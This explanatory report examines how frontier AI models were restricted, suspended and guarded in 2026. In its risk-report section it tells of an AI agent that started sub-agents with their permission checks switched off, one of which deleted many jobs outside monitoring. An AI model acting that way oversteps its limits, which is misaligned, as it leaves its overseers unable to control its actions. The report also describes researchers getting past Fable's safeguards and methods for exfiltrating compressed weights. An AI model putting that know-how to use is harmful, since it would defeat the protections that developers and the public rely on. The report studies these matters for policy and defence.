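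The start-up faces little risk from the provider, because it never agreed to the provider's terms and the weights it downloaded are the firm's own. To win a trade-secret claim, the provider would have to show that the firm took something secret and that the start-up knew or should have known this. If the government published a list of distillers, that could make it harder for the start-up to claim that it didn't know.

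Sanctions are a separate risk for the start-up. Putting the firm on the Entity List could prevent the start-up from sending it controlled technology, but would not prohibit downloading its model. Full sanctions could make it illegal to pay the firm for a licence or API access. It is less certain that they would also cover a free download, because American sanctions law exempts much published information.

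## Who may use the strongest models

Suing a customer for misusing a model is slow and may fail, so providers have good reason to choose their customers in advance. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let selected organisations use a new model before selling it to the public, and a US government order took Anthropic's best model off the market for 19 days. Model companies have also refused to supply competitors and have given some cloud companies special rights to sell their products. These measures shut out different people for very different lengths of time, though all of them are called "locking up" AI in public debate.

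### Mythos for a few, Fable for everyone

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. In a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the company said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other models to do the same soon and wanted to give the makers of important software time to fix the flaws.

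Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which describes the programme of the same name, lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model for defensive security work. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits, so many partners may have paid little or nothing at first.

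On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose organisations where losing control of software to an attacker would be catastrophic. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect over 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The programme then had roughly 200 members, at most about one in a thousand of the organisations and individuals that Anthropic thought would probably need tools this strong.

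In the same announcement, Anthropic said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a public release. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the company had changed its position. Anthropic says it had been improving the safeguards for months and had doubled the staff working on them in the last month, so the safeguards may have been nearly ready on 2 June. The company also had a financial reason to hurry, since it had recently filed confidentially to sell shares on the stock market, according to Fortune (2026).

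Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy access to the model, but customers outside the approved group could not use all its capabilities. Fable sends flagged requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, as it does with suspected distillation. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It would have happened much more often for a biologist, because at launch Fable sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus.

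By November, Anthropic had replaced the invitations with an application process. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one programme for security teams and another for life scientists. Approved customers must normally let Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days so that it can check for misuse, as must Fable customers. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is much greater in hacking. Anthropic said in June that the classifiers had kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its hacking tests.

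### Nineteen days without Fable

The export order of 12 June applied only to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check a user's nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the official letter did not explain the security concern. It said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

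Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the demonstration code. If that is right, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from a Chinese company. But Anthropic ran these tests itself while trying to get the order lifted, and the government has not published its own evidence.

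On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it.

Before Fable returned, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. It also blocked more harmless coding requests. In addition, Anthropic promised to:

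- give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards
- notify officials quickly of significant ways around those safeguards
- provide staff and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.

Anthropic describes these promises as an extension of work it was already doing. But it made them while its best product depended on the government's goodwill, so it is hard to tell how voluntary they were. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

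The order may have a lasting effect on how companies identify their customers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If providers build such checks, the government could cut off foreigners next time without cutting off Americans. An order would then do much less harm at home, so it would be easier to leave in place.

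### GPT-5.6 goes to 20 partners first

While Fable was offline, the White House's cybersecurity and science offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI began a preview of GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. The company planned to give 20 partners access, according to Quartz (2026), and it shared their names with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argues that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from businesses, security teams and foreign partners. OpenAI went along with it as the quickest way to a wider release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined the model, and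 OpenAI released it to the public on 9 July.

Officials and OpenAI described the process differently. The Information reported that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". A White House official later said that the government neither required nor granted permission, and that companies alone decided when to release a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the official cited an executive order of 2 June, in which President Trump had ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI voluntarily agreed to submit its customer list. But the request came less than two weeks after the government forced OpenAI's main competitor to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat it as more than a suggestion.

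The restrictions also divided Trump's supporters. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that limiting access to American models went against the strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

| Restriction in 2026 | Customers with access | Time until the public had access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from 7 April | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | 63 days, when Fable 5 came out with some abilities blocked |
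| Fable 5, from 12 June | None | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6, from 26 June | About 20 partners | 13 days |
| Mythos 5 and its successors, from 9 June | Approved organisations | Still restricted in November |

### Cutting off competitors

Companies have been less willing to make exceptions for competitors. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a coding tool, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored its access within weeks. That timing suggests Anthropic acted mainly because of OpenAI's planned purchase, not the shortage.

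That August, Anthropic also stopped OpenAI from using Claude through the API, except for safety tests and comparisons between models. It said OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude for their own development work. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms from China and other countries it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. Its stated reasons included distillation and the risk that a foreign government could force a company to hand over data. The ban seems not to have stopped determined distillers, given the size of the campaigns Anthropic reported in 2026, but it did shut out overseas subsidiaries that wanted to buy Claude openly.

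OpenAI did something similar a year later. Shah and Kalia reported that SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says that Musk's companies had a record of breaking contracts, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership. OpenAI gave Cursor the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, but withheld its next model, Astra.

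Cursor lost the right to include OpenAI's models in its own subscriptions. Individual programmers could still use the models inside Cursor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI directly, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). Cursor said OpenAI's models made up about 5% of its traffic, though it had an interest in making the loss sound small.

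### The competition-law argument

OpenAI sells Codex, a coding agent that competes with Cursor, and IDC thinks the withdrawal makes Codex stronger. Competition lawyers would ask whether this is foreclosure, which means weakening rivals by withholding something they need.

A simple calculation shows when that would pay. Suppose OpenAI earns $10 a month in profit from each person who uses its models in Cursor, and $25 from each person who uses Codex. If it cuts Cursor off, it loses $10 for every user affected and gains $25 for every one who moves to Codex. It breaks even when this share of them moves:

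$10 ÷ $25 = 40%

If half the users enter their own keys and keep paying OpenAI as before, the company loses money only on the other half, and would break even when 20% of the original group moved.

OpenAI could answer that Cursor's users don't have to leave Cursor, because they can choose Claude or xAI's Grok there instead. If they do, OpenAI loses the sales and Cursor is barely weaker. A foreclosure claim requires that the withheld product be hard to replace, and several companies sell models good enough for a coding tool.

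American law also gives companies a lot of freedom to choose their customers. But in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a dominant ski company that had ended a profitable arrangement with a smaller rival. Cursor's situation is somewhat similar, since OpenAI had worked with it for nearly four years, but a court would first have to find that OpenAI had monopoly power. European rules on switching between cloud services would not help Cursor either. They protect customers who choose to leave a provider, as The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) points out, but not those a provider drops.

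The argument would be more persuasive if all the leading developers behaved this way. Anthropic also sells a coding agent, so it has the same incentive as OpenAI. An independent toolmaker that lost access to both would have to rely on Google, xAI or open-weight models. Windsurf was in more danger than Cursor because many of its users had come for Claude.

Security software may be a better test case than coding, because Anthropic sells a product in this market and also decides who else may use the best tool for making one. Its product, Claude Security, scans a customer's code for flaws, and by November it ran on Mythos 5.2. A company that wants to build a competing scanner on Mythos needs Anthropic's approval. Anthropic has approved some large security companies, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were among the first Glasswing partners, but smaller competitors had to do without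 the model in the meantime.

### Exclusive sellers and preferred suppliers

Deals between model developers and cloud companies are often exclusive, but the exclusivity has usually limited who may sell a model, not who may use it. Until 2026 the most important such deal was between OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October 2025, Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its Azure cloud was the only outside cloud that could offer the OpenAI API. This exclusivity was to last until a panel of experts agreed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence. Any business could still become an Azure customer.

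The arrangement came under strain in February 2026, when OpenAI made a deal with Amazon worth up to $50 billion. The deal made Amazon's cloud the only outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). According to Constellation Research's *Amazon, OpenAI forge multi-faceted partnership*, Microsoft kept the ordinary API, which handles each request separately, while Amazon got a new service that lets agents keep their memory between requests. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had legal concerns about whether this breached its rights.

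On 27 April Microsoft and OpenAI gave up most of the exclusivity. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has sole rights, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud (OpenAI, 2026). New products still go to Azure first unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Amazon began offering OpenAI's models the next day. It later sold the GPT-5.6 models at OpenAI's prices (Amazon, 2026).

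Anthropic's two largest cloud backers, Amazon and Google, do not have sole rights to sell Claude. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists both as sellers of the model, along with Microsoft. Amazon was not among the clouds listed as offering the faster, more expensive version. Mythos Preview was also available through all three companies to customers Anthropic had approved.

A preferred supplier has a weaker position than an exclusive one. In October 2025 Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, named Anthropic's Claude a preferred model for its AI agents in regulated industries such as finance. It announced a wider partnership with OpenAI the same week. Preferred status can bring Anthropic a lot of business, because many customers never change the default, but Salesforce can still offer other models and Anthropic can still supply Salesforce's competitors.

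Exclusivity would mean that only one customer could use a frontier model. None of the deals above goes that far. OpenAI agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's own applications, but everyone else could still buy the standard ones. Microsoft may have come closer, with rights that ordinary customers can't buy. Its October 2025 terms let it keep rights to model weights and included rights to OpenAI's confidential research, which the companies defined to include models meant only for internal use.

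Sole access would be very expensive. The buyer would have to pay the developer more than all its other customers combined, and compensate it for those customers becoming used to, and loyal to, a competitor's product. A government might pay that much for a military advantage, but a company would usually do better to buy the developer.

### Safety, scarce chips, copying or profit

The companies usually say they restrict releases for safety reasons. If that is the real reason, a restriction should cover dangerous abilities, admit people who can use them for defence, and loosen as safeguards improve. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos mostly meet these tests. Anthropic gave the model to Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, and released the same model to the public once it had classifiers for the dangerous subjects. It also charges the same for Mythos 5.2 as for Fable 5.2, so approved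 customers do not pay extra.

Defenders had only a short head start, however. On 26 June, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with it on a hacking test while using about a third as many output tokens. Anthropic had predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Glasswing's members had used the time to find over 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said that checking and fixing them was now slower than finding them. A restriction of two or three months helps only with the flaws people fix in that time.

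A shortage of chips can't explain why Mythos 5.2 is still restricted. Fable 5.2 is the same model, and answering a hacking question takes no more chips for an unapproved customer than for an approved one. A company short of chips would ration everyone by price or quota, whatever they asked about. Anthropic did this too when it launched Fable 5, planning to include the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until it had enough capacity. Scarcity may also help explain why Mythos Preview's price was two and a half times that of Mythos 5.

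A company worried about copying would block likely distillers and monitor its other customers. That worry explains Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies and its distillation classifiers better than it explains the Mythos restrictions. Distillers mostly want coding and general reasoning, which Anthropic sells to the public through Fable. If copying were Anthropic's main worry, it would have limited Fable to approved customers too.

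Commercial advantage best explains the refusals to supply competitors. Anthropic cut off Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it and restored access once that risk had passed. OpenAI's reasons for dropping Cursor are harder to separate, because it would withhold its newest model whether it expected Cursor to break its terms or wanted to hurt a competitor. OpenAI kept supplying its existing models for another 76 days, which suggests that it was not worried about immediate harm.

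Commercial motives could also have played a part in the limited release of Mythos. Calling a model too dangerous to sell is good publicity, and it flatters the customers who get the model. Sceptics made this point about Anthropic in April. But publicity alone wouldn't require finding thousands of real vulnerabilities in other companies' software. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI objected to the limits that the government had requested on the release of its own model, and wanted them to end.

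### What anyone can still buy

Between April and November 2026, access to the strongest Claude model became much wider and cheaper for most kinds of work. In April, the strongest one then cost $125 per million output tokens, and only about 50 organisations were allowed to use it. In November, businesses could buy Fable 5.2, the best general-purpose model, from Anthropic or any of three large cloud providers. It cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than Fable 5.1.

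Some people still can't buy what they need. Security researchers without Anthropic's approval get an older model's answers to many of their questions. Biologists are in a similar position, though Anthropic now blocks fewer harmless questions. Chinese-owned companies can't legitimately buy Claude, and customers elsewhere outside the United States have lost access to it within hours because of an American order. An open-weight model is attractive to them even if it is weaker, because no provider or government can switch off a copy they already have.

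## Protecting the weights from theft

A stolen copy of a closed model gives its holder the same independence as an open-weight download. Developers have to guard their weights against everyone from amateur hackers to foreign intelligence services. According to Anthropic, no frontier developer can yet withstand the most sophisticated state attacks.

### A secret in constant use

A company could keep the only copy of its weights on a disconnected drive in a safe, but then it couldn't serve customers. To do that, it loads the weights onto many servers, usually in several data centres and often in buildings that belong to a cloud partner. Each new site gives attackers another target, and some sites are more secure than others.

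The company can encrypt the weights while they are stored or sent between buildings, but the chips need the actual weights to compute each token. An ordinary server therefore holds them in readable form whenever the model is running, and an intruder who controls that server can read them.

The research organisation RAND nevertheless considers weights easier to protect than most of an AI company's other secrets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) notes that a frontier model's file is terabytes in size, so copying it is slow and easy to notice. Most employees need the model's answers but never have to read the file. An engineer can remember a model's architecture, however, and many engineers need to know it. Some research secrets can be revealed in a brief conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

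### RAND's five levels

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. The methods range from exploiting outdated software and stealing passwords to tampering with suppliers' equipment, bribing employees and storming the building. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 were probably feasible for states but not for criminals or ordinary insiders.

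RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and defined a security level to stop each class. Each level also requires the protections of every level below it. RAND defines SL5 by the attacks it should stop, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes specific controls, one of which appears in the last row.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
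|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access controls, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
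| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A physical cap on data leaving a sealed-off area that holds the weights |

The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about what states can do. "Usually" also leaves a lot of room for failure. If a company's defences stop 95% of attacks and an adversary makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

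1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

RAND put an operation at the SL4 level if a leading state could mount more than 100 like it in a year, though not all against one company.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper they were "not even fully" at SL3. Security at that level would keep out most criminals but not a capable state such as China.

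Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Outside reviewers can miss weaknesses as well as defences that a company keeps secret. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report.

Anthropic's own documents suggest a similar rating. The company calls its current protections ASL-3, a level on its own scale that is different from RAND's SL3. According to a security blog's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic aims these protections at criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so on paper ASL-3 falls a little short of it. The reviews reportedly put the company at about the same level.

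The standard used to be slightly stricter. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic changed a footnote that had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends stronger security for the industry than Anthropic itself commits to. It recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons or automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to research on better ones. The company says it can't promise more on its own, because if careful developers paused to improve their safeguards, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.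 This argument serves Anthropic's interest in continuing to release models, but it could still be right.

Anthropic may not have much time to secure its weights, because it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. In October, Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets 1 July 2027 as the target for completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The target isn't tied to a RAND security level.

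OpenAI has had a framework linking safeguards to its models' abilities since December 2023. In 2024, RAND noted that such frameworks didn't yet include concrete security plans. In September 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with Claude's help, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Stealing a company's weights takes more than breaking into its systems, but an intelligence service has far more people and money than Hacktron.

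### Fewer people, sealed chips

The cheapest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Lisa Thiergart said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that AI companies still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. RAND recommends that even authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. This also helps against outsiders, since a hacker with an employee's password can do whatever the employee can.

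Anthropic requires two people to approve access to its weights, allows only approved programs to run, and makes users with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. These are among ten controls in its August risk report. The public version withholds caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell how completely Anthropic applies those six.

Companies now have to restrict their AI agents as well as their employees. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of servers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring didn't cover these agents, and staff found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks the agent made an honest mistake, but the company has no record to check.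 It has since added controls that would probably have prevented the incident.

Protecting the weights while the model runs takes special hardware. In confidential computing, a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. The company's system releases the key only after verifying that the chip is genuine and running approved software. Someone who takes over the rest of the server then sees only encrypted data. The method still depends on the chip having no exploitable flaw. It also requires AI chips that support it, which is why RAND asks for it only "when available".

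SL4 also calls for specialised devices at every connection to the outside, and for hardware that stops intruders from erasing their traces in the security logs. Guards keep visitors' electronics away from the servers because a nearby device could pick up their signals.

### Three hours or 130 days

An intruder who gets past all of this still has to move the file out of the building. How long that takes depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection. For a file of 1.4 terabytes:

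1.4 trillion bytes × 8 = 11.2 trillion bits

at 1 gigabit per second: 11,200 seconds, or about 3 hours

at 1 megabit per second: 11.2 million seconds, or about 130 days

If copying the weights takes 130 days instead of three hours, the company has months to discover a theft that could otherwise be over before anyone on the night shift notices. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests setting a copying speed slow enough for staff to catch a thief but fast enough for regular backups.

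A cap on outgoing data works against every kind of digital attack, including ones nobody has thought of. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no thief can have taken more than 10 gigabytes over the network, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise it.

But the data centre also has to send customers their answers. If a token takes up four bytes, 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for roughly 600 people receiving 50 tokens a second each. Serving 20,000 people at once would take 32 megabits per second. A thief who used all of that bandwidth could copy the weights out in four days.

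He couldn't take it all without cutting off the customers, which would expose him. If the company set the cap 10% above what its customers needed, he would have 3.2 megabits per second to use and would need about 40 days. The company could slow him further by compressing the answers, since text compresses very well, and lowering the cap to match. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that the most capable model should never write to customers. A weaker model outside the protected area would send it short questions, get replies of a few bits and write the full answer.

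The scheme needs a model that is much bigger than the output it sends out, so it suits text better than video. Thieves can also use compression. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) calls strict upload limits one of the most effective defences but examines how far compression could weaken them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), preliminary work from 2024 found that a thief could probably shrink a model to about one bit per weight. If the 1.4-terabyte file used 16 bits per weight, the thief would have to move only a sixteenth of it:

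1.4 terabytes ÷ 16 = 87.5 gigabytes

130 days ÷ 16 ≈ 8 days

If the developer already stored the model at 4 bits per weight, the thief could shrink it only fourfold and would need about 32 days to steal it. Compression this severe damages the model, but a thief with enough chips can repair some of the damage by training it further.

A thief might also take a different part of the file from each of several data centres, so that each centre's cap slowed him less, or hide pieces of it in answers that look ordinary. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the outgoing text is what the model would have produced. This is meant to make a covert theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours. By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights, and was running it on the systems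 that serve customers.

None of this would stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive, so a company needs to control who enters the building and what they carry, as well as its network traffic.

### What has leaked so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights. RAND counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. The first was the LLaMA leak of 2023. The second was the leak of a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. In both cases the developer had given the weights to outsiders, and someone then passed them on.

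Other security failures at AI companies have involved something less valuable than the weights. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ took source code from Microsoft. Source code can reveal how a company builds its products, but nobody can run a trained model from its code alone. In the spring of 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw to get an unauthorized API key, which gave them access to Mythos Preview, then still restricted, for about two weeks. They could ask it questions but took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

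The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Skilled state hackers often stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and many of RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level operations they knew of had never become public. But a state that had stolen American weights would have less reason to let its companies run huge distillation campaigns, unless it was keeping the stolen models for its own agencies.

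### What a thief gets that a distiller doesn't

A thief gets the original model, while a distiller gets only an imitation.

| | Thief | Distiller |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | All of them | Mostly those it collected answers about |
| Blocked subjects, such as hacking | Available once the thief removes the safeguards | Harder to copy, though some ability may carry over |
| Hidden reasoning | Complete | Summaries, unless it gets around the defences |
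| Work still to do | Find enough chips to run the model | Train a base model, then fine-tune it on the answers |
| Using the result openly | Risky, since the developer could recognise its own model | Common so far |

The subjects that a model's safeguards block are the ones that matter most to governments. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a model's refusals may keep someone who trains a copy on its outputs from recreating its dangerous abilities. Refusals offer no such protection against someone who has the weights. A thief who stole the weights of Fable 5, for instance, would also have Mythos 5, since they are the same model with different safeguards.

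Stealing a model's weights also makes it easier to distill. The thief can query the model without limit, read its full reasoning and see the probability of every token, with no provider to ban his account. A company could use those answers to improve its own model without ever revealing the stolen one.

For most commercial purposes, though, distillation is a better option than theft, because it is cheap and carries much less legal risk. This could change as providers make distillation harder. Anthropic acknowledges in its August risk report that its stricter customer checks and its defences against distillation make theft more attractive by comparison.

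A stolen model also loses its advantage quickly. In June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put America's lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If he was right, a Chinese company that stole the best American model would gain at most six to nine months before Chinese developers caught up on their own. A transfer that took 130 days would leave less than two months of a six-month lead.

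This calculation treats the theft as a single event. An intruder who remains undetected can steal each new model and keep up with the developer. A brief advantage is also enough for some uses. A state that steals a model good at finding software flaws could break into its targets within weeks, and that access may outlast the model's advantage.

### Who should pay for better security

Moving beyond SL3 would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information, Rosen told the Financial Times. It would also slow the development of new models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Researchers get less done when they can't freely connect to outside services or need a colleague's approval for routine work.

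In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two. By October, it had built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security and was running work on them to measure the loss of productivity. It planned to start running some models in isolated environments soon. It hadn't put the same effort into physical security.

If isolation made research 10% slower, the company would lose about five weeks of progress in a year, or a fifth of a six-month lead. If a theft would erase the whole lead, isolation would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of a theft that year by more than 20 percentage points. The real threshold is probably higher, because a thief who gets one model doesn't automatically get the next.

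That calculation covers only the company's lead. If a hostile state used a stolen model to attack hospitals or power grids, most of the damage would fall on people with no connection to the developer. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend less on security than everyone else would want. This is the best argument for legal requirements. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the newspaper that the companies "could do a lot more and should frankly be required to".

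A requirement would also keep American developers from gaining an advantage over each other by neglecting security. It would still slow all of them relative to China, where developers that publish their weights don't need to guard them after release. Anthropic makes a similar point about developers that don't follow its recommendations, though it would be one of the companies paying for compliance.

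Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and provide specialist help. That seems a sensible way to divide the cost, because companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford guards and special hardware but can't buy secret intelligence about who is trying to break in.

Delaying security upgrades could make them much more expensive. Edouard Harris, co-author of a 2025 report on data-centre security, warned that dozens of sites might prove impossible to upgrade to the necessary level, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. He and his co-author thought that even the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable.

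## Compute and know-how as barriers

Better security does not stop a rival from training its own model, which takes chips and people who know how to use them. AI companies use chips to run experiments, train the final model, and serve it to customers. A rival short of chips may have enough for one of these uses but not another.

### What one training run costs

Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) developers used to train well-known models. It also combines benchmark results into one capability score, on which GPT-5.5 is about eight points ahead of GPT-5.

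| Model | Released | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, less than the margin of error, with about an eleventh of the compute. Epoch AI marks its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative, but even if GPT-5 used only a third of the estimate, K2.5 would still have used about a quarter as much as GPT-5. Grok 4 used far more compute than any other model in the table and still scored below GPT-5, so buying the most compute isn't enough to put a company in the lead.

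Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into money like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An Nvidia H800 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Assuming the chips reach 25% of that and rent for $2 an hour, K2.5's final training run took 6.5 million chip-hours and cost about $13 million. GPT-5's would have cost about $150 million on the same chips. A university can't afford $13 million for one run, but Alibaba, one of Moonshot's backers, easily can. The cost of the final run therefore keeps out small competitors but does little to stop a well-funded one that is willing to arrive a few months late.

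### The experiments a follower can skip

The final training run costs less than the work that comes before it. A developer first tests ideas on models of different sizes, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu worked out what share of spending on research compute went to final runs at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

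| Company | Research compute in a year | Share spent on final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax (to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai (to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |

A leader has to run many expensive experiments because it doesn't know which ideas will work. Some ideas improve a small model but not a large one, and the only way to find out is to train the large one. A follower can learn which ideas worked from papers and rumours, or by studying how the leader's model behaves. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough, as it was with o1. Distillation also saves the follower compute.

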